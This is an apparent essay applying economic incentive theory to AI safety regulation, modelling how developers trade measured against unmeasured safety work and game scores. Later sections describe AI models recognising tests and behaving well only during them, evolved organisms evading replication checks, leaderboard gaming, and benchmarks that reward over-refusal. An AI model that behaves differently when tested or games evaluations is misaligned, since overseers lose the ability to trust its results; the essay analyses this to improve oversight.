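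In the worked example, unmeasured work was essential and the developer did some without a reward, yet the best reward was above zero because the two tasks competed less than perfectly. If the cost of the interaction rises from ½t₁t₂ to 0.9t₁t₂, the best reward falls from 0.75 to about 0.02, and a reward of one third is enough to end unmeasured work. Proposition 1 is therefore best read as a limit that a developer approaches as its staff and computers become more interchangeable between tasks.

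Bonuses and penalties for timing are common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buildings are more standardised than homes, so buyers can specify and check quality more easily. They concede another plausible explanation: homeowners keep changing their minds about the design, which would make a fixed deadline unworkable. The contrast fits their theory but does not prove it, and field tests in schools and factories provide stronger evidence.

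### When measured work makes unmeasured work cheaper

The argument reverses if C₁₂ is negative. Doing more of one task then lowers the cost of the other. Economists call such tasks complements, and they call tasks that raise each other's cost substitutes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding teachers for basic-skills test scores becomes more attractive, and the reward should increase with the strength of the complementarity.

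We can see how much this matters by changing the sign of the last term in the developer's cost, so the cost becomes ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂. We also reduce the developer's own motive from 3 to 1 per unit, so the developer still starts with two units of each task.

| Reward α | Measured work in both cases | Unmeasured work, substitutes | Safety, substitutes | Unmeasured work, complements | Safety, complements |
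|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |

Measured work is the same in both cases at every reward, so a regulator could not tell from the scores whether a company's safety had risen to 24 or fallen to zero. It would have to find out what had happened to the unmeasured work.

The relevant interaction between the two kinds of work is in the developer's costs. In both cases, each kind of work needs the other to produce safety, but this does not stop the first developer from abandoning one of them. It would lead a company to look after both only if the company itself bore the consequences of neglecting its safety culture. People sometimes overlook this condition when they defend a narrow test by arguing that companies will naturally look after both because good scores are worthless without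 good safety culture.

### Which case fits AI safety research

Nobody appears to have estimated C₁₂ for an AI developer. There is reason to expect measured and unmeasured safety work to be substitutes in the short run, because they often need the same specialists and computers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger tests of models' security skills use ever more computing power and are becoming prohibitively expensive to build. Some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. If a regulator attached larger rewards or penalties to such tests, a developer two weeks from a release would probably have to take people off other work.

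Commenters on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the new version of Anthropic's framework, had a related argument about talent across the whole field. One estimated that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved to plans built on evaluations and on commitments tied to their results. Another thought this was overstated and pointed to continuing work on techniques for reducing misalignment. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety. After the first commenter listed some names, the METR employee conceded that an earlier claim had been too strong, but still denied that METR had greatly reduced the supply of talent.

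If the 60% figure is roughly right, it suggests that skilled people are scarce enough that one kind of safety work draws them away from another. But it describes a shift across many organisations, made because people believed in a strategy and not because of any legal reward. It also concerns building tests, whereas a developer facing a regulator would be trying to do well on them.

Measured and unmeasured alignment work may plausibly be complements too, especially over a longer period. If a required test leads a company to build tools for recording and searching its models' reasoning, it can use the same tools to look for problems that nobody has listed. Tests can also turn up surprises, as OpenAI's did with the breach of Hugging Face. And a company can hire and train more researchers if it has a few years.

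Whether rewarding tests draws effort from unmeasured work probably also depends on the kind of work. Open-ended research on unfamiliar failures seems most likely to lose effort, because it needs the people who are best at designing and passing tests. Security culture depends more on managers' attention and on how they treat staff who report mistakes, and a serious testing programme could strengthen it or turn it into paperwork. Companies might even become more willing to delay a release if a rule forced all of them to spend longer on testing, because a company that waited would lose less ground to rivals. On balance, it seems safer to assume that testing will take effort from other work in the weeks before a release, and from research that depends on a few experts. Records of how companies assigned staff and computing power before and after a rule took effect would be much better evidence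 than these arguments.

There is more support for the assumption that developers do some safety work even when their score earns no reward. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as only one part of its approach to safety, and mentions its research on societal impacts as another. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Williams and Freund welcome the list but would have liked a commitment to minimum staffing or investment for those goals. Without such a commitment, this is the kind of work that the model predicts a company will cut when the reward for a measured task rises.

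Companies may do such work out of self-interest. Anthropic expects that missing its goals would reflect poorly on it, and other companies may fear losing customers after an accident. In the model, the source of the motive doesn't matter, provided that the motive doesn't depend on the score and the reward doesn't change it. Psychologists and some economists dispute that rewards leave such motives unchanged.

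Unmeasured work seems closest to being essential for catastrophic risks, where a single neglected weakness, such as poor protection of a model's weights, could undo everything else. For everyday harms such as abusive language, measured improvements are worth something on their own.

### Models with developers as agents

Some of the models described here treat an AI developer as the agent, but none of them divides the developer's safety work into measured and unmeasured parts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask model to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), but with the AI system as the agent. They advised designers that it may sometimes be better not to reward an easily measured outcome if other important outcomes cannot be rewarded.

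*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* has the closest analogue to C₁₂ in a model of regulated developers. The general-purpose company and the specialist each invest in performance and safety, and a term in their costs determines whether the two investments help or hinder each other. When they help each other and the regulator sets a safety minimum for the general-purpose company, that company exceeds it. When they hinder each other strongly, one company concentrates on safety and the other on performance. The pattern is the same as in Holmstrom and Milgrom, but the two tasks are safety and performance, and the regulator can observe safety perfectly.

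A minimum safety standard can backfire by shifting effort from one company to another. In one of the model's examples, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 with no regulation. If only the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.49, the product's safety falls to 0.49, because the general-purpose company invests less, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such effect. In its model, minimum safety levels increase investment whether the regulator imposes them on the provider or on the firms that use its system, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The paper attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and partly to its lack of direct competition between specialist firms. Because the paper treats safety as a single quantity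 and sets catastrophic risks aside, neither result settles what would happen to unmeasured work. The disagreement shows that such predictions depend heavily on assumptions about costs, which nobody has checked against companies' accounts.

Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, treat the developer as the agent of the user who buys the system. The developer chooses between high and low effort on alignment. If the user can observe that effort and the developer dislikes risk, the best contract pays a fixed reward. This resembles Proposition 1, but this model has no second task to protect, and the fixed reward instead insures the developer against bad luck. If the user cannot observe the effort and the developer is indifferent to risk, the developer should keep all the benefits of the system and pay the user a fixed price. The developer then has a full incentive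 to choose the right level of effort. A regulator can't easily copy this, because much of the benefit of a safe system goes to people who never buy it, and nobody can total that benefit and transfer it to the developer.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) models a regulator as the principal and a company as the agent. Its main example is a lender that trains an algorithm to decide who gets credit. The regulator can restrict the data used in training, examine the finished algorithm before the lender uses it, or wait and judge the results. Results depend partly on who applies for loans and on the state of the economy, so judging by them risks punishing the lender for bad luck. Examining the algorithm beforehand avoids that risk and can prevent harm, though it may cost more.

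In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, an examination of this kind lowers σ², the variance of the measurement noise, which is a reason to attach a larger reward to the result. But it doesn't change the numerator of their formula, which includes the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. In the worked example, which had no noise, a reward of 3 still reduced safety to zero.

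## Distortion: the gap between what a score rewards and what makes AI safe

Even a perfectly precise alignment score can reward the wrong work. Sears once paid its car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. It could measure those profits accurately, but mechanics could raise them by talking customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) uses the case to show how agents do what they are paid to do, which may not be what the principal wants.

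Distortion is the mismatch between actions that raise a measure and actions that achieve the principal's aim. George Baker analysed it in 1992, a year after Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper. Gibbons later popularised a version of the model that expresses distortion as an angle. In *Inside Organizations* (2009), he credits this version to Feltham and Xie.

### Distortion as an angle

Suppose a developer can take two kinds of action, in amounts a₁ and a₂. Each unit of the first adds f₁ to safety and g₁ to the score, and each unit of the second adds f₂ and g₂. Safety is then f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. We can draw f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) as arrows with an angle θ between them. If they point the same way, the score rewards each action in proportion to how much it adds to safety.

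The actions cost the developer ½a₁² + ½a₂², and it is indifferent to risk. If the regulator pays α for each point of the score, the developer takes each action until the last unit costs what it earns, so a₁ = αg₁ and a₂ = αg₂. The gain in safety, minus the cost of the effort, is

α(f·g) − ½α²|g|²

where |g|² means g₁² + g₂². This is greatest when α = f·g/|g|². A regulator who could pay for safety directly would achieve a gain of ½|f|². The best reward for the score achieves only a share of that, equal to cos²θ, which is 1 when the arrows coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

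Suppose the first action is training a model to refuse known kinds of harmful request, and the second is looking for failures that nobody has listed. If a unit of the second is worth three times as much as a unit of the first, then f = (1, 3) and the greatest attainable gain is 5.

| Points per unit of each action, g | Angle θ | Best reward α | Actions taken | Gain | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
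| (1, 0) | 72° | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| (3, 1) | 53° | 0.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 1.8 | 36% |
| (1, 1) | 27° | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 80% |
| (1, 3) | 0° | 1 | 1 and 3 | 5 | 100% |

In this example, including an important action in the score matters more than weighting it precisely. A score that ignores the search for new failures achieves 10% of the gain, while one that gives both actions equal credit achieves 80%, even though its weights are badly wrong.

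Gaming gives the developer another action, which affects only the score. If the developer can also train its model to recognise the test, and a unit of that work earns one point, the 80% falls to 53% and the best reward falls from 2 to about 1.33.

In this model a distorted score mostly wastes effort. Safety keeps rising with the reward as long as the angle is below 90°, because doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder. Gibbons points out that the simple cost function rules out such competition between tasks. When tasks do compete, a distorted score can reduce safety from the first unit of reward. For each unit of reward, the developer in the previous section's first example, whose tasks did compete, did 4/3 units more measured work and 2/3 of a unit less unmeasured work. If a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much to safety as a unit of measured work, and the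 two contributions are simply added, each unit of reward lowers safety by 2/3.

### Distortion and noise

More test questions make a score less noisy but don't reduce its distortion. If a model would answer 90% of a very large question bank acceptably, its result on a random sample of 1,000 will usually fall within about two percentage points of 90%, and on a sample of 4,000 within about one. But if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, each action still adds as much to the score as before, so the angle stays the same.

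If the developer is risk-averse, noise reduces the best reward to f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), where r is again its risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the error. With g = (1, 0) and rσ² = 1, rewarding the score achieves 5% of the attainable gain. Removing all the noise would raise this to 10%, and the regulator would need a different test to do any better.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats many incentive design problems as a trade-off between distortion and risk. Firms often accept more of one to get less of the other. According to *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007), a firm may judge its chief executive on accounting figures because the share price depends on much that she can't control, but she may then neglect the long term.

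AI testers may face the same choice. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) applied the scoring methods of five harmful-answer benchmarks to the answers that 13 models gave to every set of prompts. The JailbreakBench method, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, gave the most consistent results across sets of prompts. Its unsafe rates had an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.139 for HarmEval, which uses the broader criterion of whether an answer raises ethical concerns. A regulator who wanted repeatable results might choose the narrow method and give developers little reason to prevent vaguer kinds of harm.

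The same variation in safety results can be noise or distortion, depending on how the regulator runs the test. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, wrote each of 160 dangerous requests in 20 slightly different ways and gave them to 11 models. The safety result varied between versions by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for one. This is mainly noise if the regulator picks the wording at random, but if it always uses one published wording, developers can train for it, which would distort the score.

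### Why a good correlation is not enough

A regulator can't rule out distortion by choosing a test whose past scores rose and fell with safety. A good measure induces valuable actions, and correlation alone doesn't show that it will. Baker showed this, and Gibbons illustrates the argument with a company's earnings and share price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be highly correlated, but a manager paid according to earnings will still neglect long-term investments, which affect only the share price.

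In an extreme case, safety depends on the first action plus luck, and the score depends on the second action plus the same luck. If every developer in the past data took the same actions, only luck varied, so safety and the score are perfectly correlated. But θ is 90°, so rewarding the score does not improve safety. This problem exists from the start, separately from any weakening of the correlation after a rule takes effect.

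An AI model's general capability could raise its safety scores without making it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then compared these scores with results on safety benchmarks. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the two alignment measures were hardly distinct from them. A company could raise its alignment scores by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

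They also cautioned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and Baker's argument implies that a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Comparing existing models doesn't show a regulator what a developer would do next to raise its score.

### What later studies of safety benchmarks found

Later work found a less consistent link with capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation shrank to −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. Knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

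The same audit found two scoring rules that reward plainly unhelpful behaviour. In R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm result of 18 models, but it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. These findings are more useful than a correlation for judging distortion because they show how a developer could raise a score without making anyone safer.

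Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, than if they were meant to measure the same concept. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a rule that rewarded only refusals would probably encourage excessive caution. China's standard guards against this with its bank of questions that a model should answer.

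When benchmarks agree only weakly, a regulator's choice of benchmark can decide who passes. Weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad; Desai and colleagues accept that bias or refusal may have several parts that need separate tests. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever combination of prompts and scoring the researchers used, but one finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions. Developers of middling models would gain most from lobbying over the method, because a pass mark matters most to them.

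### AI systems trained on partial evaluations

Wang and Huang base their proof that AI systems neglect unscored qualities on assumptions they call axioms. Besides the limits on evaluation and computation, they assume that the system responds to the evaluation. They also assume that each tool an AI agent uses, such as a search engine or code editor, adds at least one new quality to check, and that some pairs of tools do too, because an agent may use each tool correctly but pass information badly between them.

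They also assume that the system behaves as if it maximised a mixture of two things. It gives a weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what the developer really wants. They then define a distortion index for each quality:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

Here w is the quality's true value to the developer and r is its weight in the evaluation. If λ is ½, a quality whose weight in the evaluation is three times its true value has an index of 2, and an unscored quality has an index of ½. If two qualities are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, the developer puts more effort into the one with the higher index.

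Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort. This doesn't follow when total effort is fixed. Suppose three equally valuable qualities have indices of 3, 1.2 and 0.5, and each improves with the square root of the effort the system puts into it. The first takes so much effort that the second gets about 13% of the total instead of the ideal one-third. The index is safer to use for ranking qualities than for deciding whether one gets enough effort.

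Their other main result is that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer that tested five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. In general, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

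That conclusion holds only if a fixed proportion of tool pairs interact however many tools there are, and every quality costs at least some minimum amount to test. If each new tool interacted with only a few others, spending in proportion to the number of tools could be enough. The calculation also counts all qualities equally, although a few might account for most of the risk.

A single score is enough if it pushes a system in the right direction. In Gibbons's model, a single score with θ = 0 achieves the whole attainable gain. Wang and Huang answer the objection that a single judgment of an agent's whole performance covers every interaction by saying that a single number can push a system in only one direction, but this is a problem only if the direction is wrong. The difficulty is getting the weights right, and more scores help only if they bring the total reward closer to what matters.

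The argument about tools probably carries over to companies. If so, a regulator's tests will likely cover less of a company's risk as the company's products become more complicated, unless the regulator's budget grows quickly. Wang and Huang haven't yet tested their predictions, even on AI systems. They suggest doing so by giving the same model more tools and checking whether its unscored qualities get worse.

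### Estimating the angle for a real alignment test

No one seems to have published an estimate of θ for an alignment test, but a regulator could attempt one. It would begin by listing ways a developer might spend, say, another million dollars, such as more training on refusals, outside red-teaming, better protection of the model's weights and research on unfamiliar failures. The list should also include tricks such as training on reworded test questions.

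An action's effect on the score is easier to measure than its effect on safety. Developers could take copies of one model, spend the same amount on a different action for each copy, and run the test on all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, supports this use of benchmarks, noting that a benchmark's response to a meaningful intervention can be informative even if the benchmark is a poor measure of a broad ability. Some effects can be predicted without an experiment. For example, protecting the weights adds nothing to a score based on the model's answers. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed use isolated single exchanges, so work on how models behave over long conversations would probably add little to those scores.

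The effect of each action on safety is much harder to estimate, because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. A regulator could estimate it from independent red teams, incident records, experts' judgments, or other tests, though other tests may share the first one's faults. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for models' knowledge, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation provides little evidence about other dangers.

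Rough estimates might still be good enough to choose between tests. Suppose experts can't agree whether a unit of unmeasured work is worth one, three or ten times as much as a unit of measured work. A score that ignored the unmeasured work would achieve 50%, 10% or 1% of the attainable gain, respectively. A score that gave both kinds of work equal credit would achieve 100%, 80% or 60%, so it is better under all three estimates.

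These percentages will usually be too optimistic. If the list leaves out an action that affects only safety, or one that affects only the score, the two arrows appear closer together than they are. The regulator is likely to miss both kinds, since it can't list research that nobody has thought of and developers have little reason to tell it about their tricks.

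## Why a score predicts less once rules depend on it

Existing evidence on how alignment scores relate to safety comes from a period when little depended on the scores. Outside China, a developer with a poor result has mostly risked embarrassment. If developers needed a good result to sell a model, they would behave differently, and a score that used to track safety might stop doing so. Economists ran into this problem in monetary policy in the 1970s, and their two best-known statements of it date from that decade.

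### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England during this period, recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation. Most people now know it in Strathern's 1997 wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

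In Britain, the breakdown was sudden. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, used data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 to fit an equation that predicted a broad measure of money from income, prices and interest rates. Money grew faster than the equation predicted in nine of the next ten quarters, and the error was statistically significant in eight of those nine. As recently as March 1972, another Bank of England researcher had judged such equations accurate enough to guide policy.

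Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. In 1971 the Bank had abolished its limits on lending, and the big banks had given up their agreement on interest rates. They began to compete for large deposits, which made deposits more attractive to hold. Past data could not have revealed the size of this effect. Goodhart (2014) points out in *Competition and Credit Control* that the banks' cartel had fixed the relevant interest rates relative to one another for decades, so nobody had seen what happened when those relative rates changed. Data on alignment scores have a similar gap, because Western developers have never had to pass an alignment test to enter a market.

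### The Lucas critique

Lucas made the more general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). One of his targets was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. The large forecasting models of the day implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by choosing permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's alternative, producers see the price of their own goods before they know how other prices are changing. When their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or prices are rising generally, so they produce somewhat more. Output therefore rises if people expect inflation of 2% and get 4%. But if the government keeps inflation at 4% every year, people come to expect it, and output goes back to normal. The Phillips curve could therefore describe the past accurately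 and still fail to predict what would happen when a government tried to exploit it.

Policy also affects how strongly producers respond to a price surprise. If the general price level is as unpredictable as the relative price of a producer's goods, the producer attributes half of any surprise to demand for its own product. If policy quadruples the variance of the general price level, the producer attributes only a fifth to demand for its product, and the same surprise changes output much less.

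Lucas accepted that the forecasting models did well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence of what would happen under a different policy, since people's decisions depend on the policy they face. By the same reasoning, even if an alignment score had predicted last year's incidents well, that would not be evidence that regulators should use it to decide who gets a licence.

The Lucas critique does not imply that a relationship must get weaker. In another of Lucas's examples, a tax credit might increase investment by several times the standard estimate. We need a more specific model of what developers would do before concluding that an alignment score would become less informative.

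Goodhart thinks his law goes beyond the core of Lucas's argument by also covering the officials who set a target. They want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. An AI regulator that had promised rising safety scores would have the same reason not to examine closely how developers achieved them.

### A model of scores that developers can game

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows how relying on a score can make it less informative. Its examples are websites, borrowers and students, but the algebra applies equally to AI developers.

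Let η be a developer's true safety and γ its readiness to game the score, which includes skill and willingness. The regulator sees only the score, m. It gives each developer a treatment βm, such as more or less freedom to release models, where β is how strongly the treatment depends on the score. The regulator wants the treatment to match η as closely as possible.

A developer can raise its score by an amount b without becoming safer, at a cost of b²/2γ. Each extra point is worth β to it, so it stops when b = βγ. The score is then

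m = η + βγ

Suppose η and γ are independent and each has variance 1. Their averages don't matter, because the regulator can subtract the average amount of gaming from every score.

Before any rule exists, β is zero and the score equals true safety. A researcher who plots safety against scores finds a slope of 1, so a developer who scores one point higher is one unit safer. A naive regulator assumes this slope will hold and sets β to 1. Developers respond, the score becomes η + γ, and half of its variation now comes from gaming. In general, the slope after developers respond is 1/(1 + β²), so at β = 1 it falls to 0.5.

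If the regulator notices this and cuts the weight to 0.5, developers game less and the slope recovers to 0.8. If it then raises the weight to 0.8 to match, the slope falls to 0.61. With repeated adjustments, the changes get smaller and the weight settles at about 0.68, where it equals the slope in the data produced under the rule.

But 0.68 is not the best weight. The treatment differs from true safety by β²γ − (1 − β)η, so the expected squared error is

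(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from ignoring part of the real difference in safety between developers. The second is the error from rewarding gaming. It rises steeply with the weight, because a higher weight both causes more gaming and makes that gaming count for more. The total error is lowest when 2β³ + β = 1, which gives a weight β of about 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik also split the error in another way, into information that gaming has destroyed and poor use of the information that remains.

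| Rule | Weight β | Slope after developers respond | Error from lost information | Error from poor use of the score | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Weight that fits its own data | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Naive weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the score. With a weight of 0.68, the regulator makes the best possible use of a score that gaming has damaged. Lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error from poor use of the score, and it immediately gives developers less reason to game. Lowering it to 0.59 adds 0.03 to the error from poor use but reduces the loss of information by 0.06.

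The regulator will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once developers have responded to that weight, the slope in the data is 0.74, and any competent analyst at the regulator will say that the score deserves more weight. If developers expect the regulator to give in, they will game the score as though the weight were already higher. The regulator therefore has to commit to giving the score less weight than it will later want to, perhaps through a limit written into law.

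Regular review is a popular remedy. The essay on AI's measurement trap in Issues in Science and Technology recommends that oversight bodies continually check whether their measures still track what they should, and that every major evaluation framework expire unless renewed. This would protect a regulator from the naive rule's error. But by the same logic as before, a regulator that simply reset the weight after each check would end up at 0.68.

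In this example, expecting gaming reduces the regulator's error from 1 to 0.32, and commitment reduces it by only another 0.03. Expecting gaming matters more when gaming is easier. If every developer could game three times as much for the same reward, the best weight would be a third and the naive rule's error would be 9, far worse than ignoring the score.

A regulator may not be alone in deciding how much weight an alignment score gets. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank has no reason to underuse credit scores if its competitors use them fully. Insurers, investors and large customers could likewise rely on a published alignment score as much as the data seemed to justify, and developers would game it to impress them even if the regulator gave it less weight.

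### When the model applies

A score with no maximum loses information only because developers differ in how much they game it. If they all gamed it equally, the regulator could subtract the same amount from every score and recover what each developer would have scored without gaming. A score with a maximum can lose information even if all developers game equally, because many of them may reach the maximum. Several models already score around 98% on the Chinese compliance questions, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

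The least safe developers may also be the most ready to game the score. Similarly, Frankel and Kartik think online sellers who pay for fake reviews probably also cut corners on their products. If the correlation between safety and readiness to game is −0.5 instead of zero, the lowest achievable error in the example rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

A more serious limitation is that the model treats everything developers do in response to the rule as gaming, whereas in the multitask model some of the extra effort improves safety. Frankel and Kartik accept that their result could reverse if the regulator also wants to encourage the effort behind the score, because putting more weight on the score increases that effort. Their case for a low weight is therefore weaker the harder it is for developers to pass a test without making the system safer.

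Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, are more optimistic, because they assume that the regulator knows what manipulation costs. They consider a formula that an algorithm learns from unmanipulated data and people later try to exploit. A lender's formula, for example, might multiply each fact about a borrower by a slope. If the cost of altering a fact rises with the square of the change, borrowers alter each fact in proportion to its slope. The formula then multiplies each change by the same slope, so its predictions are wrong by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared slopes.

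Ridge regression, a standard method in machine learning, already penalises that sum, usually to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but the penalty also limits manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart go further. They judge each candidate formula on the training data as people would alter it if that formula were in use, which makes the resulting predictions manipulation-proof.

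A regulator that combined several alignment tests into one estimate of risk could do the same if it knew how hard it was for developers to raise each result by a trick. It could learn some of this by trying the tricks on copies of a model. Learning how willing each company was to use them would be much harder, and in Frankel and Kartik's model the loss of information comes from these unknown differences between companies.

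### Evidence from cars and leaderboards

Fuel ratings for European cars show that a measure can become less accurate over time. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official laboratory figures for fuel use with records from the road. Cars sold in 2001 used about 9% more fuel than their official rating, and cars sold in 2015 used about 42% more.

During those years the EU introduced binding limits on average carbon dioxide emissions, which regulators calculated from the laboratory figures, and several countries tied car taxes to them. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) found that gaming increased sharply after the tougher policies arrived. It also estimated that car buyers gained on balance, because gaming the tests was cheaper than engineering cleaner cars and kept prices down. The extra emissions harmed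 the public. AI customers might similarly benefit from cheaper products while other people bore the risk, so a regulator can't count on customers to complain about gamed alignment scores.

Much of that gap probably came from legal adjustments to how manufacturers prepared cars for the test. Volkswagen went further. It admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars contained its test-detecting software, and American regulators found that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, Volkswagen had an unusually high γ, and a regulator comparing laboratory results would have ranked its cars far too high.

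AI developers game scores even when no law depends on them. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. A company that publishes only its best result can therefore rise in the rankings without improving anything. A safety regulator would face the same problem if it let developers choose which test runs to submit.

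Scores can also become inflated by accident. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the training data. Together with the leaderboard case, this suggests that the weight on AI scores has never been zero. Any slope researchers estimate from today's models already reflects some gaming, though probably less than a licensing rule would cause.

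### Models that recognise tests

A selection process can produce the same kind of cheating as the car's software without an engineer to write it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from artificial evolution. Researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from replicating too fast, so they checked the replication rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast except during the tests.

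Kovařík and colleagues also show how wrong a tester can be if they ignore this possibility. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one would deliberately write unsafe code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises every test and behaves well during it is certain to pass all 1,000. A perfect result then leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%, however many tests of the same kind the company runs.

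AI models have become better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports an experiment by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a well-known misalignment test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%. The laboratory attributed the change to a broader improvement in the models' capabilities, which suggests it could happen without any developer trying to game the test.

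A model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of the model's good behaviour is an act. In Transluce's experiment, models' beliefs about whom they were talking to had small effects on average. The test that Neo Research used also places models in fictional scenarios, which may be easier to spot than ordinary work. Still, the trend weakens any inference from old results, because a relationship between test behaviour and real behaviour that held for models that couldn't recognise the test may not hold for models that can.

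### Measures that might survive a change of rule

Lucas thought economists could still hope to predict how people would respond to a new rule if the government announced it clearly and people understood it. They would have to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule, instead of extending a pattern observed under a single rule. Economists call a relationship structural if it stays the same when policy changes.

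Hacche's work on the money supply shows how hard it can be to discover in advance which relationships will matter after a reform. Adding the interest rate on large deposits to his equation helped explain the growth of money after the 1971 reform. But when he tried deposit rates on earlier data, from when the big banks did not yet compete for large deposits, he found no significant effect. He also warned that the experience of 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to the future.

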